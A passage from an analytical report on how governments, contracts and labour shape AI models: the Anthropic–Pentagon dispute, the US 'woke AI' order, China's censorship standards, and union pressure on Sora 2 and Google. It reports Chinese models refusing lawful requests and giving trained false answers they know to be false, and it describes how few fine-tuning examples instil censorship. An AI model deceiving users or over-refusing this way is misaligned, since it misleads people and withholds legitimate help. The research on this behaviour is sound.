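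On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it. Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies but remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain.

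### From Claude to its competitors

The exclusion substantially changed which models the military uses. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic and was putting OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini on classified networks. Lin's ruling did not reverse this, because she accepted throughout that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier.

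Changing suppliers can alter a deployed system more than changing one model would. An analyst who moves from Claude to Gemini gets a different model, trained to refuse different things, along with different filters and terms of use. The Pentagon could therefore choose a developer whose existing product and contract it preferred, without persuading anyone to retrain a model.

Anthropic's losses also gave its competitors a reason to avoid a similar dispute. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers asked about the consequences of working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to another company's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to weapons. Developers could respond by writing fewer limits into contracts or by training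 models to refuse less. Either change would be an indirect effect, and the evidence so far concerns only contracts.

### The terms OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Axios reported in February 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift, for their work with the Pentagon, the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. Some retellings overstated this as the removal of all guardrails. Much of the confusion comes from the word "guardrails", which can mean a contract term, a classifier or a trained refusal.

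OpenAI announced a classified agreement within hours of the action against Anthropic and published part of its wording. The Information reported details of Google's classified contract in April, and Axios reported details of xAI's.

| Developer | General permission | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Control of technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; no independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI runs and updates them |
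| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google must help adjust filters and safety settings at the government's request |
| xAI | All lawful uses | None reported | Not reported |

By its own account, OpenAI kept some limits in place, contrary to the claim that it lifted them all. It said it was not providing models with "guardrails off" or without safety training. It supplies the models only through the cloud, where it can run classifiers, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It did relax its contractual limits, and a few days later it strengthened the wording on surveillance after criticism, including objections from its own staff.

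OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic had rejected but kept more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. In principle, OpenAI could notice and block a use that Anthropic would never have seen. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the reported safety layer "safety theater".

His scepticism is reasonable, because the two disputed uses are hard to recognise from a single request. If an official asks a model to match 10,000 phone locations to names, a classifier like OpenAI's can inspect the request but may be unable to determine whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to people at a protest in Ohio. It also cannot determine whether an officer will review a list of targets before anyone fires. A contractual ban like Anthropic's can address such facts directly, but it works only if somebody can find out when the customer breaks it.

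OpenAI's limit on weapons also depends partly on rules that the Pentagon writes. OpenAI says the agreement refers to those rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes to the rules would not loosen the limit. Outsiders would need the full contract to check this.

Google's reported terms come closest to giving the government power over safeguards. If Google loosened a filter at officials' request, that would directly change the deployed system. But the obligation does not show that officials have made such a request. The evidence on xAI is too thin to support the claim that it removed all guardrails, though the claim is harder to rule out for xAI than for the other companies.

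Claude Gov is the best-documented case of a developer giving the US government a model with altered behaviour and weaker safeguards. The government later punished its developer, Anthropic, for being too restrictive.

### Who should set the limits on military use

The first argument for the government is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither chose Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, argues that a company may decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The D.C. Circuit's majority was also concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s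 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic replies that it never had a veto. It says that the limits were in its terms from the start, that it could not switch anything off, and that Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate their terms, but objects to the use of a law against sabotage to punish a seller for the terms it offered.

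The government's best answer is that replacing a supplier takes time. It allowed itself six months to replace Claude, and a commander who depends on a model today can't wait that long. Michael also says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it is a serious problem, because no army should have to call a software company during a battle. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but requiring the Pentagon to call for an exception would give the company one in practice.

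Developers can claim expertise in how their models fail. If an aircraft manufacturer tells an air force that a plane is unsafe above a certain speed, nobody would call that a veto over air policy. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is similar, at least as long as the reason for it is that Claude is unreliable. The government can reply that the air force still decides whether to accept the risk and has its own engineers to test the aircraft.

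The surveillance limit is harder to defend as engineering advice. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Anthropic can answer that the Pentagon should then have given up little by promising this in writing. It can also point out that American agencies may legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, which AI can combine into detailed profiles on a scale that was previously impractical. A large part of the disagreement is about surveillance that is lawful but could still amount to mass surveillance.

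Congress is better placed to close that gap than a chief executive or a defense secretary, because a law on how agencies may use AI on Americans' data would bind every supplier and survive a change of secretary. Until Congress passes one, a developer should be free to refuse a sale and the Pentagon should be free to buy elsewhere. The argument for overriding a developer is stronger if only that developer has a capability the military needs. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but also told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, which weakens the case for compulsion.

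### The order against "woke AI"

Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, of 23 July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, with attention to historical accuracy and uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not favouring what the order calls ideological dogmas, its main example being diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

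One of the order's examples was an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders, when generating images. The description matches Google's Gemini, but Google had already stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people in February 2024, after public ridicule, so the order cannot have caused that correction.

The neutrality principle sets a requirement for a model's answers, so it could have directly affected an alignment outcome. But the order softened it considerably. Vendors can comply by disclosing a model's ideological judgments through its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message), specifications, evaluations or other documents. A developer with a slanted model could therefore either change the model or describe the slant. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems.

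The White House budget office issued its guidance in December 2025. Agencies must obtain four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, system or training data, often called a card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Agencies can request more information when they need it, including details of training, system prompts and bias tests. The guidance discourages them from demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. It sets no minimum score for neutrality and requires no particular test.

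Large developers already published most of the required documents, so the basic requirements can't have added much work. The penalty is more serious, because the vendor must pay for the system's removal if an agency cancels a contract over a violation of the principles that the vendor failed to fix. This gives developers a reason to keep their models from giving embarrassing answers, but lets them decide how.

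In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, published a draft contract clause that would have barred AI systems from refusing work because of a vendor's own discretionary policies. Applied literally, the clause would cover refusals trained into a model's weights as well as the written usage policy, so a developer might need to build a separate government model, like Anthropic's Claude Gov, to comply. The draft shows how far a buyer could go, but it is not evidence that any developer changed a model.

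### Tests of political even-handedness

Two leading developers published tests of political bias in the months after the order. OpenAI's, from October 2025, uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, phrased from different political positions. It checks for five faults:

- giving the model's own political opinions
- presenting one side more fully than the other
- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
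- refusing political questions without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors.

Anthropic published its test of political even-handedness in November 2025. It pairs requests that differ only in their politics, such as one for an essay defending a Republican health policy and one for an essay defending a Democratic policy. A second model compares the two answers. If one is three careful paragraphs and the other is a short list full of warnings, the pair fails, even if each answer looks acceptable alone. The test has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

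Small differences between those scores mean little, because Anthropic chose the questions and used one of its own models as the main judge. A model that argued equally strongly that vaccines do and do not cause autism would also look even-handed, but would fail the order's other principle, truth-seeking. Developers therefore have to decide which disagreements are political and which have a factual answer, and people with different politics will decide differently.

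Much of the work behind these tests began before the order, although their dates suggest that the order prompted them. OpenAI's published rules for its models already barred them in February 2025 from pursuing an agenda of their own. In April Meta said it was trying to correct a left-leaning bias in Llama. Anthropic says some of the character traits it uses to train Claude to be even-handed date from early 2024. GPT-5 came out two weeks after the order, too soon for the order to have affected much of its training.

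System prompts provide no better evidence. xAI made two changes to Grok's system prompt before the order. In early July 2025 it told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well, and it withdrew the instruction within days, after Grok had praised Hitler.

Developers may have expected something like the order, since Trump and his allies had complained about biased AI for months. They also had a commercial reason to avoid bias, because a chatbot that lectures people on one political side will lose customers. These explanations are hard to separate, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presented its test as a response to the order. The order may well have encouraged them to publish results, which would help them sell to federal agencies, but that is a change in documentation rather than in how the models behave. A developer's admission that it had retrained a model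 to satisfy a contract, or a neutral version sold only to the government, would be much stronger evidence that the order had changed a model's political behaviour.

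## China's content rules and what Chinese models refuse to say

China's rules set minimum scores for how models handle political content, whereas the US order on "woke AI" set no minimum score for neutrality. In one of the Chinese tests, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so researchers can separate what a company has trained into a model from what its website blocks.

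### From socialist values to test questions

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They require generative AI to uphold the "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official set of national and civic ideals, and ban content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed this process in 2024.

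The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. An earlier draft would have required a government review of every model and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan, according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. The final text calls for companies to take effective measures rather than achieve perfect results, so it did not specify how good a model's answers had to be.

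TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, introduced the numbers in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Developers submit an assessment based on this document when they register a service. A national standard with largely the same numbers, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft the national standard.

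| What the developer tests | Required result |
|---|---|
| Each source of training data | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content, or the developer can't use the source |
| The filtered training data | At least 96% acceptable in a manual check of 4,000 items, and 98% in an automated check of a tenth of the data |
| Answers to 1,000 risky questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
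| 300 questions the model should refuse, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| 300 questions the model should answer, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under socialist values, including incitement to subversion, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, breaches of privacy and unreliable medical information. A Western developer would also try to prevent many of the risks on the list.

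The test questions that a model should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes, so a developer can't pass by training a model to refuse everything about Chinese politics. The model has to discuss these subjects acceptably, which gives the developer a good reason to teach it official positions.

The samples are small enough that a cautious developer will aim above the pass mark. A model with a true refusal rate of 95% on forbidden questions would fail a 300-question test by chance more than 40% of the time. At 97%, it would pass about 98% of the time.

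TC260 and the 2025 standard both define model-generated content as what the model produces directly, before any other processing. A filter that deletes forbidden answers afterwards therefore doesn't help a developer reach the required 90%. The model's own answers have to be acceptable, which bears on the claim that politics works only indirectly. The 2025 text suggests "safety fine-tuning" as one way to make them acceptable.

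It is less clear how strictly officials apply the tests. The 2025 standard is formally a recommendation, and its translators at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, doubt that the government can enforce the more stringent parts. The 2024 document let companies test themselves and explain any shortfall. But the CAC also runs its own audits, which focus on answers to politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment report quoted by Pan and Xu. After a campaign from April to July 2025, the CAC said that companies including 360 had become better at blocking such content. This is a rare account of named companies changing a safeguard under official pressure, though the CAC was describing its own success.

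### How a developer can remove an answer

A developer that doesn't want its chatbot to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 can start with the training data. If 60 of 1,000 sampled articles (6%) from a Hong Kong newspaper break the rules, the developer has to skip the whole site, including the 940 harmless articles. It then filters the remaining data with keywords, classifiers and manual checks. TC260 also prohibited training on any information that China blocks online, but the 2025 standard's rules on data sources don't include this clause. Filtering is unlikely to remove every trace of a famous event, and a model can piece it together from passing mentions.

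Post-training is more precise. The developer collects sensitive questions, pairs them with approved replies or refusals, and trains the model on the pairs. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested how many examples this takes. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and trained a small Alibaba Qwen model on the mixture. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%), and its mathematics and science scores hardly fell. Ten censored examples were enough to reach 98.5% when they all used the same refusal sentence. The training also made the model censor sensitive Chinese topics that the examples hadn't covered.

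Filters around the model can catch what training misses. The standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and developers must check both what users type and what the model writes. Under the 2024 document, companies were to take measures such as suspending users who entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day. Since 2025 each company has set its own limit.

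Outsiders can see DeepSeek's filters at work. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the company's R1 model on 646 politically sensitive topics through its official API. Some requests returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, and that message must have come from software around the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how the filters in DeepSeek's app can also interrupt an answer or overwrite it.

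### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on Chinese social media. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China, all versions of GPT or Llama, each refused at most 2.8% of the time.

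The models also gave false answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the foreign models. The evidence that Chinese and foreign models differ is therefore much stronger for refusals than for errors.

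*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat Chinese politics as sensitive or are cautious in general. Comparing models from different countries can't separate these explanations, so the study changed only the place in each request. It used 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or writing a statement of opinion. Each had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country. The percentages below are refusal rates for the English versions.

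| Setting of the request | Four Chinese models | Four US models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
| Foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| Invented country | 29% | 0.3% |

When asked for help with a petition in a Canadian city, Moonshot's Kimi gave a practical plan. It refused the same request for Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels.

The four Chinese models, which included DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, were especially reluctant to help people organise. They refused 60% of requests to mobilise others, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. Even when the planned activity supported the government, they refused to help organise it 54% of the time. Earlier research found a similar pattern among human censors of social media in China, who tolerated a good deal of criticism but suppressed posts that could lead people to act together.

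Counting only refusals can underestimate censorship. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models gave evasive or heavily qualified answers 23% of the time, compared with 2% in English. Their broader comparison tested whether Chinese models were more reluctant than US ones to help with harmful political requests in particular. It was much less conclusive than the experiment with places, and the difference was not statistically significant.

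*InfoOps Bench* (2026) also found large differences between Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests based on harmless claims, but only 18% of those based on factual claims critical of China. Compliance dropped by 55 percentage points for V4 Pro, and by less than 10 for ten of the 19 models tested. Some of the blocking came from the companies hosting the models, so the results don't reflect the models' behaviour alone.

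The US government's testing institute, CAISI, also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as US models, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI is part of a government that wants people to avoid Chinese AI. When its parent agency, NIST, announced the evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to declare that "American AI dominates". But university researchers found the same general pattern.

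### What remains in the downloaded weights

A downloaded model runs without the filters on the developer's website, so any censorship that remains comes from the weights. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 still censored its answers when run this way. They collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three Western models did not classify as harmful. In 97% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, such as that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, instead of openly refusing. A model trained to pass both of TC260's refusal tests might well behave like this, since it would also fail if it refused too many questions on permitted subjects.

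The questions were chosen because R1 censored them in English, so they can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors sensitive questions in general. Naseh and colleagues therefore wrote another 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored every question on 66 of them. When they translated the original questions, R1 censored nearly 100% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

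DeepSeek-V3 censored only 13% of the original 10,030 questions, while R1 censored all of them. DeepSeek built both models from the same base model, so the pre-training text can't explain the difference. Some of the gap is artificial, because the questions were selected to catch R1. The researchers also used V3 through Microsoft's cloud rather than running it themselves. But the gap is probably too large for those reasons alone, and post-training is the obvious remaining explanation.

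DeepSeek also released six smaller models, based on Qwen and Llama, that it had trained on R1's answers. They censored no more than 0.3% of the questions. Distillation evidently doesn't pass on R1's refusals if the training examples contain few of them. Alibaba had pre-trained the four Qwen-based models in China, so learning from Chinese text was not enough to produce R1's behaviour.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested whether models give false answers because they never learned the truth. It used 90 questions that one Qwen3 model often answered falsely, and checked answers against more than 1,500 facts, such as the symbols people use to remember the Tiananmen protests. In ten attempts per question, a small Qwen3 model's answers included 26% of the facts. After the researchers trained it to be honest about unrelated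 subjects, its answers included 73%. The new training data contained nothing about the sensitive topics, so the model must already have known the additional facts.

Qwen3 models could also recognise many of their own false answers. When the answers were presented as another model's work, Qwen3 judged them nearly as well as an uncensored model did. This makes the falsehoods look much more like trained dishonesty than ignorance. Three larger models, including Qwen3.5 and a later version of R1, also scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty on these deliberately difficult questions.

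*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity connected with Chinese government positions in a DeepSeek-R1 model, and a similar one in Qwen3. These patterns are further evidence that the effects of political training are in the weights, although the behavioural tests alone establish this.

### Retraining the refusals away

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to answer the questions it had avoided. Its staff identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 questions in several languages, and released the retrained model as R1-1776. The new model showed none of R1's usual forms of censorship on Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions, and it reasoned about as well as R1. But it wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests.

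In a more recent example, a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but a model distilled from it said the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities" (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*).

None of the methods that Casademunt and colleagues tried removed every falsehood, and they cite earlier work that found traces of political refusals in supposedly uncensored model versions. Training one Qwen model on ordinary chat examples made it more truthful, but training it on the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek made it less truthful. Distillation can therefore pass some of one model's dishonesty to another, even if the developer avoids passing on most of the refusals.

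The Chinese government can't stop people abroad who download a model from removing its refusals. But most people won't retrain a model with hundreds of billions of weights, so the developer's choice of what it refuses still strongly affects what they read.

### Training data, company caution or the rules

Chinese websites have censored political events for decades, and a model trained on them will absorb some of the gaps and official language. If this were the main cause, the models should do much worse in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. That second difference also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so general technical weakness is an unlikely explanation.

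Other studies show a less consistent effect of language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking censored heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which asked about political figures, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more in Chinese. The models may have refused some of those questions because they didn't recognise the person.

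The rules might explain part of the language gap. TC260's 2024 document didn't specify which languages the test questions had to cover, so developers could concentrate on Chinese. The 2025 standard requires questions in every language a service supports. If developers follow it, newer models should censor more consistently across languages. Liu and colleagues found high refusal rates in English among models released in 2026, which fits this prediction, but nobody has tested it by putting the same questions to successive versions of a model.

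Company caution explains some refusals. The US models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused 23% of the requests about China and almost none of the others, although no Chinese regulator was assessing them. Chinese developers have stronger reasons to be careful, since they could lose their service over a forbidden answer, while an unnecessary refusal usually does them little harm. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, even though three of the four could reliably tell criticism from mobilisation when asked to classify the requests. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

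The standard does not require a model to withhold travel advice, and a developer whose model often did so would exceed the limit on unnecessary refusals. This excessive caution is an indirect effect of the rules. The developer chooses a wide safety margin because of the penalties, much as Anthropic did with Fable's classifiers. Refusing to help someone incite separatism is a direct effect, because the standard lists that content and sets the required refusal rate.

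There is weak evidence that Chinese models have become more censored over time. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study released before the Measures took effect, refused far less often than the later ones. But it is only one model, and its academic origins may have made its developers more relaxed about censorship. According to a US government memo reported by Pakistan Today, newer versions of Chinese models showed more signs of censorship. However, DeepSeek released V3 and R1 about a month apart under the same rules, and only R1 censored nearly everything it was asked. The rules evidently left the company some freedom over how much censorship to train into the weights.

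A version of the same model made only for foreigners would be a better test, because the Measures exempt services not offered to the mainland public. The nearest evidence is in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, for which Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. They found a division between Chinese models aimed at international users and those aimed at domestic ones. But these were different models, so their developers may have differed in other ways. DeepSeek gave foreign downloaders a censored version of R1 even though the Measures didn't require the censorship, perhaps because maintaining two versions was more trouble.

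Chinese internet companies also had to censor political content long before 2023, and they would probably have applied the older rules to chatbots even without the Measures. The Measures and TC260's tests may therefore have affected how thorough the censorship is more than whether it exists. But the older rules were political decisions too. State censorship explains the refusals far better than training data or ordinary commercial caution does, because the refusals closely follow Chinese political boundaries and the models know a lot about the subjects they avoid. Pan and Xu, however, stress that their study doesn't establish a causal link.

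### Whether obedience counts as alignment

Of the political decisions considered so far, China's rules provide the strongest evidence that politics can directly affect a model's dispositions. State bodies specified a behaviour, set a pass mark and asked developers to test the model's unfiltered output. Researchers then found that behaviour in downloaded weights. The evidence is incomplete because no published record shows that DeepSeek's engineers trained R1 to pass TC260's tests. R1 was released before the 2025 standard, so only the 2024 document and the older rules can have influenced it.

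A defender of the indirect view could point out that refusals are easy to train, as the experiment with 30 examples showed. The standard is much less demanding about what engineers find difficult. It requires developers to use "technical measures" to make answers more accurate and reliable, but sets no minimum score for either. The Chinese case therefore doesn't test the indirect view if that view covers only properties nobody yet knows how to produce.

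The moral objection is that a model which repeats state propaganda is obedient rather than aligned. A student who asks what happened in 1989 and gets a slogan has received a worse answer, and Casademunt and colleagues use Chinese models because they are convenient examples of dishonesty. On this view, China's rules confirm the undisputed point that a government can damage alignment, but provide little evidence about whether it can produce alignment.

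Alignment always requires somebody to decide what a model should be aligned to. Anthropic and OpenAI also decide which requests their models refuse, and their users didn't elect them. But that doesn't make every choice equally good. Falsehoods harm users no matter who orders them. People can also criticise OpenAI's rules openly and switch to another chatbot, whereas China blocks ChatGPT and censors complaints about censorship.

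Chinese rules appear to have changed what models refuse and how honest they are, with a mostly negative effect on honesty. The claim about direct influence doesn't depend on whether the change was an improvement. A government could use the same kind of test for purposes that most people would support. TC260's 2024 document already tells developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help create biological weapons, but it sets no separate pass mark for any of these.

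## Strikes, unions and staff protests

Actors, staff at AI companies and the contract workers who rate models' answers have all put pressure on developers. They can't set a pass mark for a model, as Chinese officials did, but they can withhold work that developers need, such as performances, research or thousands of judgements about which answer is better. The best-documented technical change followed a complaint from an actor whom the developer did not employ.

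### Actors, studios and Sora 2

American screenwriters went on strike in May 2023 and actors in July, partly over AI. Under the contract that ended the writers' strike, studios may not treat AI output as a writer's work or make a writer use AI, and they must tell writers when material the studio gives them came from AI. The actors' contract requires studios to get a performer's consent and pay the performer before using a digital replica. Studios must also notify the union and give it a chance to bargain before using a synthetic performer in place of a human one.

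Both contracts bind film and television studios, not AI developers. A studio needs an actor's permission to use a replica, whichever model produced it, but the contract doesn't require the model's developer to block requests for one. The strikes therefore limited what some customers could do with AI. There is no public evidence that any developer changed a model because of them.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, dealt with a developer directly two years later. On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model and app that generated short videos with sound from written requests. At first, users could generate a copyrighted character unless its owner opted out. After studios objected, OpenAI said within days that it would move towards an opt-in system, which blocks a character until its owner agrees. For real people's faces and voices, OpenAI's policy had required an opt-in from the start,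 according to the joint statement that SAG-AFTRA (2025) later issued with the company. Summaries such as Particle.news' *OpenAI Tightens Sora 2 Likeness Controls, Joins SAG-AFTRA on Opt-In Protocol* attribute OpenAI's pledge of an opt-in system to actors' complaints, but the rule for faces and voices already existed.

An opt-out system leaves rights holders to search for uses of their material, and lets users generate videos of an actor who has never heard of Sora. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs SAG-AFTRA, told NPR that rights holders could not feasibly find every use (MPR News, 2025). An opt-in system requires the developer to recognise such an actor and refuse the request.

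OpenAI's system did not reliably block the likenesses of people who had not opted in. During the invitation-only launch, users generated Bryan Cranston's likeness without his consent, and he alerted the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October OpenAI, Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and the main talent agencies announced that the company had strengthened its guardrails for people who had not opted in. OpenAI did not change the usage policy that these guardrails enforced.

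OpenAI published no figures on how often the block failed before or after. A developer can check the request for a person's name, and check the finished frames and soundtrack for a recognisable face or voice. As with ChatGPT's name filters, a description such as "the chemistry teacher from *Breaking Bad*" could get past the name check, and neither check changes the model's weights.

The performers asked for a specific behaviour and left the method to OpenAI, so their request directly strengthened a safeguard. But organised labour deserves only part of the credit. Nobody went on strike, and OpenAI already had a policy to enforce and said it regretted the failures. At about the same time, it paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr., whom no union represented. Without union pressure, it would probably still have tightened the block for living actors, though perhaps later. The talent agencies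 listed beside the union in TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* also represented many people whose cooperation a video company would want. For historical figures, the system remained closer to an opt-out, since their estates had to ask for a block.

The stronger guardrails lasted only a few months after the dispute. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, which AP (2026) described as having alarmed Hollywood. OpenAI said that Sora used a lot of computing power and that it wanted to concentrate on business products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). These reasons had little to do with actors. A spokesperson told Engadget that the research team would continue to work on simulating the world, for robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported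 that the app and website would close on 26 April and that developers' access would end on 24 September.

### Google's staff and the Pentagon

Google had an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Employees protested when the contract became public in March 2018. About 4,000 signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), and Kelleher (2018) reported that dozens resigned. On 1 June, executives told staff that Google would finish the work in March 2019 and not renew the contract. The Intercept (2018) noted that the executives did not rule out other military AI contracts. Six days later, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

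Maven is the clearest case of staff pressure, including resignations, changing how a developer deployed its AI. Staff asked Google to leave the project, and it agreed within months, with no obvious commercial reason to do so. This changed who could use Google's technology and for what, but not how any model behaved. It also restricted Google much more than the Pentagon, which continued Maven with other suppliers. The Intercept (2019) reported that other technology giants had wanted the contract.

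Google's public website carried a promise not to develop AI for weapons until February 2025, when the company removed it. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, and that the number later reached about a thousand. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He drafted a framework of red lines and oversight for government contracts, but *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner) says Google signed without evaluating it. The company told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military, and it kept the contract.

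Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs and automation had weakened their bargaining position since 2018. The market had also changed, which probably mattered more. By May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, and the government had punished Anthropic for refusing them. In 2018 Google could give up one contract and keep its other government business, but in 2026 its managers had reason to fear that giving in to staff would harm the company much more than ignoring them. The protest was also smaller, partly because Google had told its employees so little that some didn't know about the deal.

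OpenAI's staff had somewhat better results. After they and others objected, the company strengthened the surveillance wording in its own Pentagon agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Customers were boycotting ChatGPT over the same agreement, so it is hard to say how much the staff contributed. The documented change was to the contract's rules on use, and there is no evidence that OpenAI altered a classifier or retrained a model in response.

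Some of Google DeepMind's British staff are trying to make their influence permanent through a union. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. The vote covered only existing members, not all of the roughly 1,000 staff the union hoped to represent. The members want Google to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU said the campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini. No effect on Gemini has come to light.

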